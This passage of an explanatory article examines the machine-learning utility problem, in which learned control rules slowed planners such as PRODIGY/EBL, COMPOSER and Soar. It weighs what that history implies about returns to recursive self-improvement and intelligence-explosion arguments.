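# The utility problem as evidence about returns to recursive self-improvement

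## The utility problem and the argument for an intelligence explosion

The utility problem is a failure of machine learning in which knowledge that a program learns to improve its performance makes it perform worse. Researchers came across it in the late 1980s in programs that wrote themselves new rules as they solved planning tasks. After enough tasks, some of these programs were slower than they had been before they learned anything. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid, accelerating rise in the capability of AI systems. Its supposed cause is recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements also make it better at producing further improvements.

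The utility problem and the intelligence explosion hypothesis developed in separate literatures, and hardly anyone has published on what the first implies for the second. An explosion requires self-improvement to keep producing net gains, and the utility problem is a documented case in which it stopped doing so. It is unclear how far that case generalises.

### Rules that cost more than they save

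A courier delivering parcels in a strange town searches for each address by picking a street at every junction and, on reaching a dead end, going back to pick another. One lane towards the station stops at the railway embankment. The courier already knows that streets cross a railway only at bridges and tunnels, so this one failure is enough to support a general rule, which the courier writes on a card: if the address is across the line, skip any street without a crossing. This is explanation-based learning (EBL), which means learning a general rule from a single example by explaining the example with existing knowledge. The card holds a control rule, a learned rule about which options to try, prefer or skip. The cards save a lot of walking, but at every junction the courier has to look through the stack to see which ones apply. The time this takes is the match cost. It hardly matters with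 ten cards, but with several thousand, walking into the dead ends would be quicker.

*A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems* (Francis and Ram, 1994) works out when learned control rules make a problem-solving program slower. If every step offers b options and the solution is d steps long, an unguided search examines C states, where C is on the order of b^d. Control rules reduce this to a smaller number, C′. Let m be the time needed to fetch the possible moves at each state, and R the time needed to match the whole rule library. The search takes C × m without rules and C′ × (m + R) with them. Learning has therefore made the program slower if C′ × R exceeds (C − C′) × m, meaning that matching the rules takes more time than examining fewer states saves.

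Adding rules to the library can reduce the search only so far, because no rule can bring it below the d steps of the solution itself. But on an ordinary serial computer, the time spent matching rules keeps growing roughly in proportion to the number of rules.

In a hypothetical problem with three options at each step and a six-step solution, C is 729. If the rules cut this to 100, and checking one rule takes a tenth as much computation as fetching the moves, the rules save 629 units of search. But each rule in the library adds 10 units per problem, so only 63 rules are enough to wipe out the gain. If the rules led straight to the solution in six steps, the break-even point would rise to about 1,200 rules. This form of the utility problem, in which matching many rules takes more computation than the search they save, is called swamping. It is the most common form, and the one Steven Minton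 found in the planner PRODIGY/EBL.

Francis and Ram define the utility of a learned item as the change it makes to expected performance, on a chosen measure such as run time, over the problems the system will meet. A correct rule about a situation that almost never comes up can have negative utility, because the program keeps spending time checking it. To decide what to keep, a learner therefore needs an evaluation signal as well as a test of truth. An evaluation signal is anything that shows whether a change made the system better, such as a measured run time, a won game or a passed test.

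### Good's argument and the question of returns

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

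The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if a machine can design a better successor, progress slows if each generation is only slightly better and much harder to produce. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence yields a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems one can then design. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use economic models to make the same objection. They argue that even AI that can do all AI research by itself need not set off an explosion if ideas become harder to find or some scarce input slows the loop.

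Yudkowsky (2013) made this gap the main question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that asks how much more cognitive work a system gets back when it uses its cognitive work to improve its own cognition. Yudkowsky calls this the returns on cognitive reinvestment and illustrates it with the Chicago nuclear pile of 1942. The pile's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced through fission. When k is below one, the reaction dies down. In the 1942 experiment, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the pile down. Yudkowsky disclaims any argument by analogy from uranium to minds, but the pile does show how small a difference can separate a process that levels off from one that keeps climbing. In the metaphor, a k below one gives an "intelligence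 fizzle", and a k slightly above one gives a "combustion", in which growth gradually quickens as AI takes over more of the economy's work. An explosion needs k to be well above one.

The argument that recursive self-improvement will fizzle starts from search, as the utility problem does. Most search spaces are exponentially large, so a linear gain in performance takes exponentially more computation. A system that puts w units of work into improving itself therefore gets a return of about log(w), and reinvesting that return raises it to log(w + log(w)). If w is 1,000 and the logarithms are natural, the first return is 6.908, and the second and third are both 6.915 to three decimal places.

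Yudkowsky offers human evolution as a counterexample. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, although the logarithmic view implies that later gains should be much harder to achieve. Chess programs provide evidence on both sides. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed program only linear gains in search depth and rating. Yet Deep Blue, the machine that played Garry Kasparov, had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 used better algorithms to reach 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Yudkowsky concludes that no single law of returns covers all these cases and that we have to examine the causes in each. That is sound advice for the utility problem too, since it shows the returns for only one kind of system.

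### The returns parameter

Later work replaced the metaphorical k with a quantity that people can try to measure, the returns parameter r. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. In the simplest case, software "doubles" when its efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher.

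Suppose that today's software took 100 units of research to produce, that AI systems do all further research, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. If r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency requires two doublings of cumulative research. The first requires 300 new units, which bring the total from 100 to 400. The second requires 1,200 new units, which bring the total to 1,600. The second doubling is four times as much work, with twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes two months. The next two doublings take four months and eight months.

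If r is 1.2, the first doubling needs about 78 new units and the second about 139. Twice as many researchers do this 1.78 times as much work in 89% of the time. Successive doublings take 1 month, then 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71. If r stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over nine months, but physical limits would push r below one before then.

This whole calculation relies on the simplifying assumption that research input grows in proportion to efficiency. The last column of the table does not rely on it.

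| r | New research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed if research input grows with efficiency | Time needed if research input stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 2 times |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 1.78 times |

With a fixed research staff, progress slows at every value of r in the table. The acceleration at 1.2 comes entirely from the feedback.

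Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express the assumption mathematically. They model progress as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is software quality and E is effective research labour. λ measures how much extra progress extra labour brings, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as software improves. If E is proportional to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises only when λ exceeds β, which means the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

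Research input grows almost exactly in proportion to gains in the efficiency of running a model, because halving the computation per copy doubles the number of copies. Gains in training efficiency yield more capable systems instead of more of them, and Chan and colleagues call the assumption of proportionality potentially questionable in that case. It could underestimate the growth in research input, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not match one brilliant one. If it instead overestimates that growth, and research input grows only half as fast as software quality in percentage terms, r would have to exceed 2, rather than 1, before progress accelerated.

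Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes another obstacle to an intelligence explosion. If an AI system can do only some research tasks, people still have to do the rest, however many copies of the system are running. In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion therefore requires both the return on efficiency and the return on capability to exceed one. The return on capability depends on how quickly the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks.

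### Three claims about returns

People often conflate three claims when they discuss diminishing returns. The first is that returns are negative, so a further change makes the system worse. The second is that returns are positive but diminishing, so the next improvement helps less than the last one did for the same effort. The third is that returns are too low for progress to accelerate, meaning that r is below one.

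Diminishing returns do not settle whether r is below one, because even at r = 1.2 each doubling needs more research than the last. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which AI systems write papers, and enough papers double the number of systems. It considers two cases, both with diminishing returns. If successive doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the first doubling needs 2 papers and the second needs 3, the time per doubling falls from 2 months to 1.5, and progress speeds up.

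Diminishing returns also do not settle whether there is a ceiling. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives an example with a ceiling, in which a system first gains 50 per cent and then half the previous gain each time, so it never exceeds double its original intelligence. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) answers with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose terms shrink while the sum grows without limit. The mathematics is right, but it offers little support to anyone expecting an explosion, because the sum needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10 and each further unit takes more terms than the one before.

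The utility problem bears directly on the claim that returns can be negative, because adding knowledge, even correct knowledge, sometimes made a system slower. The threshold formula shows why. The problem bears less directly on diminishing returns. If the time that added knowledge saves has a limit and the time it adds does not, the net gain has to shrink before it becomes a loss. The utility problem does not give a value for r, because a planner's run time is a different quantity from the research needed to double software efficiency.

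Negative returns could still prevent an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues treat the strength of a feedback loop as the product of the elasticities along it, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. In a loop where stored knowledge is supposed to raise a system's capability, and capability to produce more knowledge, swamping makes the link from knowledge to capability negative. The loop then works against progress, however strong the link from capability back to knowledge is.

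A system with a good evaluation signal can avoid the decline by measuring the loss and discarding the new rule. But this only raises the returns from negative to zero, and an intelligence explosion needs positive returns.

### Accumulating knowledge and improving the means of improvement

The programs of the 1980s also differ from the machines in Good's argument in that they did not improve their own learning component. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes software that only modifies its own code, software that improves itself, and software that "gets better at getting better". Only the last is recursive self-improvement. A control-rule learner accumulates knowledge about planning, while the component that explains failures and writes the rules stays as its programmers left it. Yampolskiy cites Yudkowsky's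 term for this, non-recursive optimization, in which one part of the system does the optimizing and another part benefits. Some feedback remains, since a faster problem solver works through more examples and so gives the learning component more material, but learning a rule about planning does not make the next rule better.

The failure of a system that only accumulates knowledge is therefore imperfect evidence about recursive self-improvement, and it could mislead in either direction. A system able to redesign its own matching procedure might remove the slowdown that held back a system without that ability. But a system that can modify itself may still gain little from doing so. In Yampolskiy's example, someone takes a program that optimises other programs for speed and applies it to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and after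 a few more passes the gain is zero. This is plausibly because each new version runs faster but applies the same optimisations.

Yampolskiy also describes a truly recursive system as one that, in theory, escapes diminishing returns. An intelligence explosion doesn't require that, because the arithmetic of r shows that progress can accelerate even if returns diminish at every step.

### Two readings of the utility problem

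What the utility problem implies for an intelligence explosion depends on why it happened. On the limit reading, it may reflect a limit on any self-improver. Such a system has to find the relevant part of what it has accumulated each time it needs it, which takes more computation as the store grows, and it has only limited means of judging each change. On the fault reading, the problem may reflect a fault of particular programs, which used a lot of computation to match their rules and had no good way to judge what they had learned.

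Francis and Ram lean towards the fault reading. They think each utility problem comes from a specific interaction between what a system stores, how its algorithms use the store, and the hardware, and that such problems are in general not "global, emergent properties of computation". Their comparison with case-based reasoning, in which a program retrieves a similar past problem and adapts the old solution, shows how much the design can matter. Such a program consults its library once per problem, while a control-rule system consults its rules at every state. In the made-up example in which sixty-three rules cancelled the gain, a case library with the same time per operation and the same saving could grow to about 6,290 items before the gain disappeared. On a parallel machine whose retrieval time rises only with the logarithm of the library's size, swamping may never happen, provided the system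 settles on a small set of items.

That proviso gives the limit reading some support. Francis and Ram allow that a system learning in an open-ended world may never settle on a bounded set, and an intelligence explosion requires open-ended learning.

The readings lead to different predictions about a system that can search a large store of knowledge with no more computation than a small one. If the fault reading is right, the slowdown should disappear and performance should keep rising as knowledge accumulates. Under the limit reading, the loss should return in another form. For instance, stored items might interfere with one another, or the system might pick the wrong item more often as the number of options grows.

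If the match cost stays the same but the system gains a good evaluation signal, it can reject harmful changes and keep only those that help. On both readings, the outright harm can then stop. On the fault reading, the system also keeps finding useful changes for as long as the signal stays accurate. On the limit reading, acceptable changes become rarer and smaller however good the signal is, and the system's performance levels off.

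A plateau by itself is hard to interpret because it has at least two other explanations. The task may have a best possible result, as a planner's search does once it goes straight to the solution. Or the test may no longer rank candidates because they all get full marks, so further improvements would not show in the scores. Even if the fault reading were correct on both counts, the value of r would remain unknown, because a system whose returns are never negative could have an r of 0.5 or 1.2.

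## PRODIGY/EBL: a planner slowed by its own rules

PRODIGY is a planning program conceived by Jaime Carbonell and Steven Minton at Carnegie Mellon University. Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues recall in *Integrating Planning and Learning* (1995) that learning in problem solving seemed meaningless without a measurable gain in performance, so PRODIGY served as a testbed for measuring how learning affected a planner. PRODIGY/EBL adds the explanation-based learning component that Minton developed for his 1988 doctoral thesis. It accumulates control rules and has to match them at every state it searches. It keeps or discards each rule based on a running estimate of the time the rule saves and the time spent matching it.

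### From a search trace to a control rule

A planner starts with a description of a situation, a goal, and a set of operators, which are possible actions with their required conditions and effects. Veloso and colleagues give the example of a drill press making a hole in a metal part. The press must hold the part and a twist drill, and the part must already have a small guiding spot, which only a spot drill can make. PRODIGY works backwards from the goal. It picks an operator that would achieve the goal, then tries to satisfy that operator's unmet conditions. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries something else. At each step it has to choose which partial plan to extend, which goal to work on, which operator to use and which objects to use it on. Some choices waste time. The press holds only one drill at a time, so a planner that fits the twist drill first will have to remove it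 to make the spot.

*Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), which assesses the book Minton based on the thesis, describes how PRODIGY/EBL turned such episodes into rules. After each training problem, the learning component went through the search trace, a record of the planner's choices and their results. It looked for choices that succeeded, choices that failed, choices that undid something already achieved, and points where every option but one failed. A long trace contains many of these, so Minton supplied heuristics for picking the ones worth explaining.

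The system wrote rules using a procedure that Minton named Explanation-Based Specialization. The procedure begins with a very general statement, such as "pursuing this goal now will undo an earlier achievement". It replaces each term with the definition that made the statement true in the example, and repeats this until the planner can check every remaining condition directly. In the drill-press case, it might produce a rule to make the spot before fitting the twist drill whenever a part needs a hole and has no spot. The rule mentions no particular part or drill because the explanation did not depend on which ones they were. Minton proved that the procedure finds the weakest preconditions of an explanation, meaning the broadest conditions under which that explanation holds. The rule is correct if the description of the domain is correct.

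The rules were verbose, which made them slower to match, so a compression step rewrote them. It evaluated whatever parts of a condition it could in advance, merged rules that had the same conclusion, and applied domain-specific simplifications. People had to supply these simplifications, and Zito-Wolf complains that Minton never measured how much the system depended on them.

The last step was the utility filter. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that a learned rule would help as long as its conditions used simple, quickly checked terms. Minton objected that this ignores the time spent on running the rule, and a year before the thesis Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, had already stated the requirement: the cumulative benefits of applying control knowledge must outweigh the cumulative cost of testing whether it applies. *Explanation-Based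 Learning*, a set of university course notes, gives Minton's measure as a formula:

utility = (average saving × frequency of application) − average match cost

A rule might save 50 units of search when it applies and take 0.3 units to check. If it applies once in every hundred checks, its utility is 0.5 − 0.3, a gain of 0.2 units per check. If it applies only once in every two hundred, its utility is 0.25 − 0.3, a loss of 0.05 units per check. According to the course notes, rules that almost match waste more time than obviously irrelevant ones. This is presumably because the program has to test most of their conditions before one fails.

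PRODIGY/EBL estimated the averages because it did not have the true values. It estimated the time a rule saved from a single example and credited the rule with that amount each time it applied. It directly measured the time spent matching the rule. When a rule's total matching time exceeded its total credit, the system deleted it. Typically, it kept only about 20 per cent of the rules.

### What the filtered rules achieved

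Minton tested the system on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a machine shop. In each domain, the system first learned rules, then went through a settling phase in which it wrote no new rules but kept filtering the old ones. It was then tested on randomly generated problems of increasing difficulty. PRODIGY solved problems two to three times as fast with its learned rules as without them, which was close to its speed with handwritten rules. It also beat a rival method that stored whole sequences of actions for reuse in two of the three domains. Compression and the utility filter were both critical to this performance.

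PRODIGY/EBL is the best-known example of the utility problem, but with the filter, its learning worked in these three domains. It would be wrong to cite it as a program that could only get slower.

But the success depended partly on the choice and order of training problems, as Minton acknowledged. He arranged them from easy to hard because the system learned better rules from simple problems. Complicated examples tended to produce rules too specific to be of much use. *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge*, a later critique of the PRODIGY approach by Etzioni and Minton, traces this to the method itself. EBL finds the broadest conditions for one particular proof, but another proof of the same conclusion might cover many more cases. An overly specific rule has low utility under Minton's formula because it applies less often. The planner also needs more such rules to cover the same cases,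 and it has to match all of them.

Etzioni (1990), in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, argues that the system's success depended on finding nonrecursive explanations. A recursive explanation explains one fact by another of the same kind, as when the planner can clear a block because it can clear the block on top of it, and so on up the tower. A rule learned from a tower of three blocks then fits only towers of three, and each other height needs its own rule. Explanations of failure tend not to be recursive, which would account for Minton's finding that most of the useful rules came from failed choices or from goals that interfered with each other. If Etzioni is right, PRODIGY/EBL did well in Minton's domains partly because those domains happened to have short, general reasons for failure.

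### How many rules a planner can afford

In Francis and Ram's formula, C and C′ are the numbers of states searched without and with rules, m is the time spent fetching moves at each state, and R is the time spent matching rules at each state. Swamping sets in when C′ × R exceeds (C − C′) × m. Dividing both sides by C′ shows that matching can take up to m × (C/C′ − 1) at each state before the benefit is gone.

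Suppose that rules cut the search from 1,000 states to 100, and that m is 1. The rules save 900 units of search, so the planner breaks even if it uses 9 units for matching at each of the 100 states. If each rule takes 0.01 units to check, R is 0.01 × K for a library of K rules, and the gain disappears at 900 rules. Better rules help, but not enormously. If they cut the search to 10 states, the limit rises to 9,900 rules.

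Suppose instead that the time to match the rules grows only with the logarithm of their number, so that R is 0.1 × log₂ K, and that the rules still cut the search to 100 states. Matching a million rules would then take about 2 units per state, or 200 of the 900 units saved. Matching would use up the whole saving only when log₂ K reached 90, which means 2⁹⁰ rules, or more than a billion billion billion, and no learner will ever write that many. How fast matching time grows therefore matters far more than the quality of the rules, which is one of the better arguments for the fault reading of the utility problem.

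Parallel hardware alone does not guarantee that matching time grows only logarithmically with the number of stored items. Francis and Ram note in *The Utility Problem in Case-Based Reasoning* that massive parallelism can check all the stored items at once, but the time to pick the best match among n items still grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n. A single very large item can also take arbitrarily long to match, however many processors there are. Researchers working on Soar, another rule-learning system, tried to reduce matching time with better algorithms.

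Consulting the library less often also raises the limit. A case-based reasoner consults its library once per problem and can use all 900 units on that retrieval, so at 0.01 units per item the library can grow to 90,000 items before the gain disappears. That is a hundred times the control-rule planner's limit, and the factor is C′, the number of states at which that planner has to repeat its match. Francis and Ram point out that the higher limit also makes remedies such as deleting items or indexing them better more likely to succeed. Their comparison assumes that adapting an old solution takes about as much work per step as ordinary planning, and that both kinds of system reduce the search equally. They concede that both assumptions may fail in real systems.

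The time a planner can spend matching rules before they slow it down depends on C/C′, the factor by which the rules shrink the search. If learning reduced the number of options at each step, this ratio should grow exponentially as problems get longer, and a planner facing harder problems could benefit from an ever larger library. Zito-Wolf looked for this pattern in Minton's results. Some individual examples in the book showed exponential gains, but the overall data showed a consistent speedup without a clear exponential relationship between problem size and solving time. Zito-Wolf leaves open whether the cause lies in the tests, the presentation of the data or PRODIGY itself, and the domains were probably too simple to settle it. If the gain stayed at a factor of two or three, matching a growing library would use up more and more of it.

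### Rules that passed the filter and did harm

Outside Minton's three domains, the filter sometimes kept rules that made the planner much slower. In *COMPOSER*, Gratch and DeJong (1992) attribute this to two shortcuts in how the filter estimated utility.

PRODIGY/EBL used a single example to estimate how much time a rule would save. For example, a rule learned from an unusually hard problem might have saved 30 seconds on that problem. Suppose the rule applies to one problem in ten, typically saves half a second when it does, and takes 0.2 seconds to match on every problem. The filter would estimate an average saving of 3 seconds per problem and keep the rule. The true average saving is 0.05 seconds, so the rule would slow the planner by an average of 0.15 seconds per problem.

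The other shortcut was to treat rules as independent. Two rules may steer the planner away from the same dead end. Either is useful alone, but once one is in place, the other adds matching time and saves nothing. Zito-Wolf describes a related problem in which useless rules dilute the savings that the filter attributes to good ones, so its ratings of both are wrong.

PRODIGY/EBL therefore had an evaluation signal that was fairly sophisticated for its time, but the signal could be badly wrong about particular rules. Gratch and DeJong tried to repair it with COMPOSER, without changing the planner or the rule generator.

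COMPOSER starts with no control rules and makes one pass through a set of randomly drawn training problems. After each problem, the generator adds new rules to a pool of candidates. As the planner searches, it checks every candidate's conditions and records in the trace where each would have applied, but does not act on any of them. COMPOSER then finds the paths a candidate would have cut off, adds up the time the planner spent on them, and subtracts the time spent matching the candidate. The difference is the candidate's incremental utility on that problem, which is the net time it would save the current planner.

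This method gives a figure for every candidate from one run. The more obvious method would be to solve each problem once with no candidates and once more with each candidate switched on by itself, which takes 21 runs per problem for 20 candidates. The drawback of the single run is that the planner spends time matching candidates without yet benefiting from them.

COMPOSER averages a candidate rule's utility over successive problems until the values are consistent enough for a decision. Let X be the rule's average utility so far, V the standard deviation, and n the number of problems. The test, which A. Nádas published in 1969, is satisfied when n exceeds a² × (V/X)², where a depends on the confidence the user asks for. Gratch and DeJong asked for 90 per cent, which makes a about 1.64. The test then takes 11 problems if the standard deviation is twice the average, and 68 if it is five times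 the average. In their experiments a decision took 15 problems on average and never more than 85.

COMPOSER removes a rule from the pool if its average is reliably negative. If one or more rules have reliably positive averages, it adopts the best of them and discards its statistics on all the rest, because those statistics described a planner without the new rule. In the example of two rules for the same dead end, COMPOSER now tests the second on a planner that already avoids that dead end, and the rule fails.

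Gratch and DeJong compared the two systems in three domains. STRIPS, the robot-and-rooms domain, came from Minton's work. The other two were AB-WORLD, where PRODIGY/EBL had learned harmful rules in Etzioni's experiments, and BIN-WORLD, where Gratch and DeJong had seen it do the same. Each system trained on 100 problems and then solved 100 test problems, and the researchers repeated this eight times with different problems. The table gives the average time for the 100 test problems and the average number of rules.

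| Domain | No learning | PRODIGY/EBL | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIPS | 2,323 seconds | 622 seconds, 20 rules | 382 seconds, 4 rules |
| AB-WORLD | 266 seconds | 311 seconds, 11 rules | 210 seconds, 1 rule |
| BIN-WORLD | 346 seconds | 6,020 seconds, 2 rules | 346 seconds, no rules |

In STRIPS both systems learned useful rules, and COMPOSER's four did better than PRODIGY/EBL's twenty. In AB-WORLD the eleven PRODIGY/EBL rules that passed Minton's filter slowed the planner by about 17 per cent, while COMPOSER's single rule made it faster. In BIN-WORLD PRODIGY/EBL's rules made the planner seventeen times slower.

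In BIN-WORLD, PRODIGY/EBL kept two rules on average, so the result is not swamping in the usual sense of too many rules. Gratch and DeJong report that COMPOSER quickly discarded one rule there that was very slow to match, while PRODIGY/EBL retained it. The threshold formula still applies, because R is the total matching time, however many rules contribute to it. But the assumption that each rule adds about the same small amount fails here, and limiting the size of the library would not have helped.

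Two of the three domains were chosen because learning had already gone wrong in them, so the table is weak evidence of how often learning hurts a planner. But it shows that a filter that worked well in its designer's test domains can fail by a wide margin elsewhere.

Gratch and DeJong also tried selecting rules without measurement. Following Etzioni's theory, they built a version of the system that kept every rule with a nonrecursive explanation and rejected the rest. It was the slowest system in all three domains, and in BIN-WORLD it took 6,305 seconds. The best rules were nonrecursive, but so were many of the harmful ones, so inspecting a rule's form could not replace timing it. Etzioni's own program, STATIC, had done well in AB-WORLD, which Gratch and DeJong attributed to its different rule generator.

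### What the statistical test could and could not do

COMPOSER's test sometimes let harmful rules through. Over all 24 training runs in *An Analysis of Learning to Plan as a Search Problem* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992), COMPOSER adopted 43 rules, of which 39 helped and 4 did harm. That is an error rate of 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent that Gratch and DeJong had set. (The paper gives 11 per cent, which is the rate for STRIPS alone, where all four mistakes occurred.) The harmful rules tended to do little damage, as one would expect, since a large loss shows up quickly in the averages. Gratch and DeJong also found that COMPOSER undercounted the match cost of bad rules when many candidates were in the pool. This never made a bad rule look good, but it illustrates how hard it is for a program to measure its own use of resources accurately.

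In BIN-WORLD, the test prevented a seventeenfold slowdown but produced no gain. A sound evaluation signal therefore raised the returns to learning from steeply negative to zero. The test could only accept or reject the rules the generator proposed, and no rule appears to help in that domain.

The test can also miss real gains. Two rules may each slow the planner when used alone but speed it up when used together. COMPOSER evaluates one rule at a time against the current planner, so it rejects both. Evaluating every combination is infeasible. In STRIPS the generator produced 57 different rules, which make about 10⁷⁶ possible sequences, and COMPOSER used an average of 165 evaluations. It makes one improvement at a time and stops when no single change helps, which may well leave the planner much slower than the best combination of rules would make it.

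The small number of rules that COMPOSER adopted is weak evidence for the limit reading, on which useful changes become rare however good the signal is. The generator proposed only rules that corrected inefficiencies it had observed in small artificial domains, and a few rules may have removed most of the waste. A generator that proposed more varied rules might have achieved more with the same test. Developers of language-model agents now face the same question when they test edits to an agent's stored skills before accepting them.

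A stricter test is possible but slow. Greiner and Jurisica (1992), in *A Statistical Approach to Solving the EBL Utility Problem*, present PALO ("probably approximately locally optimal"). A change that speeds up a planner on some problems can slow it down on others, so its value depends on the distribution of problems, which nobody knows exactly. PALO estimates that distribution from samples and adopts one change at a time, much like COMPOSER. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final system performs within ε of a local optimum, a point where no single available change improves performance. The user chooses δ and ε.

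PALO's guarantee requires a great many examples because its bounds have to hold in the worst case. The bounds depend on the largest saving a rule could make on one problem, rather than on how much the savings actually vary. In BIN-WORLD, Gratch and DeJong set this maximum at 150 seconds, the longest that any problem had taken, although the average problem took about 3.5 seconds. The number of examples required rises with the square of the ratio of the maximum saving to the average saving.

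Gratch and DeJong's version of PALO adopted nothing within the 100 training problems. When they let it continue, it adopted its first rule after 1,182 examples in one of the two domains where useful rules existed, and after 6,069 in the other. In BIN-WORLD it had adopted none when they stopped it after 10,000. Harmful candidates also stayed in the pool longer, so each training problem took more time. But PALO's first rule in AB-WORLD produced a faster planner than COMPOSER did, and Gratch and DeJong believe PALO would outperform all the other systems if it had enough examples. COMPOSER chooses rules partly by how steady their savings are, which favours rules whose benefit it can confirm quickly over rules that save the most.

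COMPOSER's training also took time, and the published timings allow a rough estimate of how many problems it had to solve to recover that time. In STRIPS, training took 4,133 seconds, while an untrained planner needs about 2,323 seconds to solve 100 problems. The additional 1,810 seconds of training saved about 19 seconds per problem, so COMPOSER recovered the time after about 93 more problems. In AB-WORLD, an additional 1,401 seconds saved about half a second per problem, so recovering the time would take around 2,500 more problems. In BIN-WORLD, COMPOSER took more than 3,000 additional seconds to determine that it should change nothing. PRODIGY/EBL's training there took even longer, 6,383 seconds in total.

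These amounts matter less the longer the improved planner stays in use. A factory that solves the same kind of scheduling problem for years can ignore them. A system that keeps changing itself is worse off because each change it adopts makes earlier measurements obsolete, as in COMPOSER, so testing has to start again. Gratch and DeJong note that neither their method nor PALO directly weighs the expected improvement against the effort of finding it.

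### Learning without new knowledge

All this evidence concerns a restricted kind of learning. *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (Dietterich 1986) distinguishes programs that acquire new knowledge from programs that only become faster at using what they have. One example is LEX, a program that learned heuristics for solving integrals. Given unlimited time and memory, LEX could already solve any solvable integral by trying its methods in every combination, so learning only let it solve the same integrals sooner. By this definition, a system's knowledge includes everything that follows logically from the facts it holds, so making one of those consequences explicit adds no knowledge.

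PRODIGY/EBL belongs in the same group as LEX. Zito-Wolf stresses that each of its control rules had to follow from the descriptions of the domain and the planner. It could not learn anything that these descriptions did not already imply. In the job-shop domain, for instance, it could not have learned from experience that one machine tends to break down on Mondays. Etzioni showed how much was there from the start with STATIC, which analysed a domain's definition without working through any training problems and matched PRODIGY/EBL's performance in each of Minton's problem spaces.

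Even under this restriction, a system with a complete and correct description of its task can improve greatly by making better use of what it already knows. Dietterich also considers an ideal chess player, who knows the rules of the game and in that sense already knows the best move in every position. By that standard, a real chess program could improve from beginner to world champion without learning anything new.

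In AI research, someone has to run an experiment to find out whether a new training method works, because the answer does not follow from what researchers already know in the way that the best chess move follows from the rules. PRODIGY/EBL's failures and successes are thus poor evidence about the part of self-improvement that involves finding things out. *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)* (Rosenbloom, 1990) shows that explanation-based learning is not always limited to what follows from knowledge the system already accepts. If the system's starting theory contains elements that it does not yet accept as true, training examples can increase its belief in them, and the same mechanism then supports rote learning and generalisation from several examples. Minton's system had no such elements, since it relied on a theory that was complete and correct from the outset.

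The larger difference from recursive self-improvement is that the learning component did not improve. PRODIGY/EBL came closer to recursive self-improvement than one might expect, because it had a theory of its own planner as well as of the domain, and used that theory to explain why the planner had gone wrong. But it had no such theory of its learning component. COMPOSER's four rules in STRIPS made the planner six times faster but did not make the rule generator any better at producing new rules.

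## Soar: learned rules that are costly to match, and how the cost was cut

A single rule that was very slow to match probably caused most of PRODIGY/EBL's poor performance in BIN-WORLD. Soar, a problem-solving program that John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell developed in the 1980s as a basis for general intelligence, had the same problem. At every step, Soar matches all its learned rules, called chunks, against the current situation. Its learning mechanism adds chunks but never deletes or changes them, so Soar has no counterpart to Minton's utility filter for deciding which rules to keep.

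### How one chunk becomes expensive

Soar treats every task as a search through possible situations. When its rules conflict or don't determine the next step, Soar has reached an impasse, and it starts a subgoal to resolve it, for instance by trying out the options. When the subgoal produces an answer, Soar learns a new rule through chunking, a form of explanation-based learning. It traces back through the rules that fired to find the facts, known before the impasse, on which the answer depended. Those facts become the new rule's conditions, with variables in place of particular objects, and the answer becomes its action. The next time the conditions hold, the rule supplies the answer without an impasse.

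*The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) shows what can go wrong with a task in which Soar must find a path from point A to point B, four moves away on an endless square grid. Soar's description of the grid records only that each point is connected to four others. With some guidance, Soar considers four possible moves at each of the four steps, 16 in all, and reaches B. It learns a chunk that amounts to the rule "if you are at x, and x is connected to y, y to z, z to w, and w to the destination, move to y." The rule is general, since it covers any two points with a path of four moves between them, whatever the direction.

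To apply the rule, the matcher has to find points that fit the variables. There are four candidates for y, four for z given each y, and so on, so the matcher builds 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches, or tokens, for a single step of problem solving, compared with four without the chunk. For a path of p moves, it builds (4^(p+1) − 4)/3 tokens, or about 1.4 million for ten moves.

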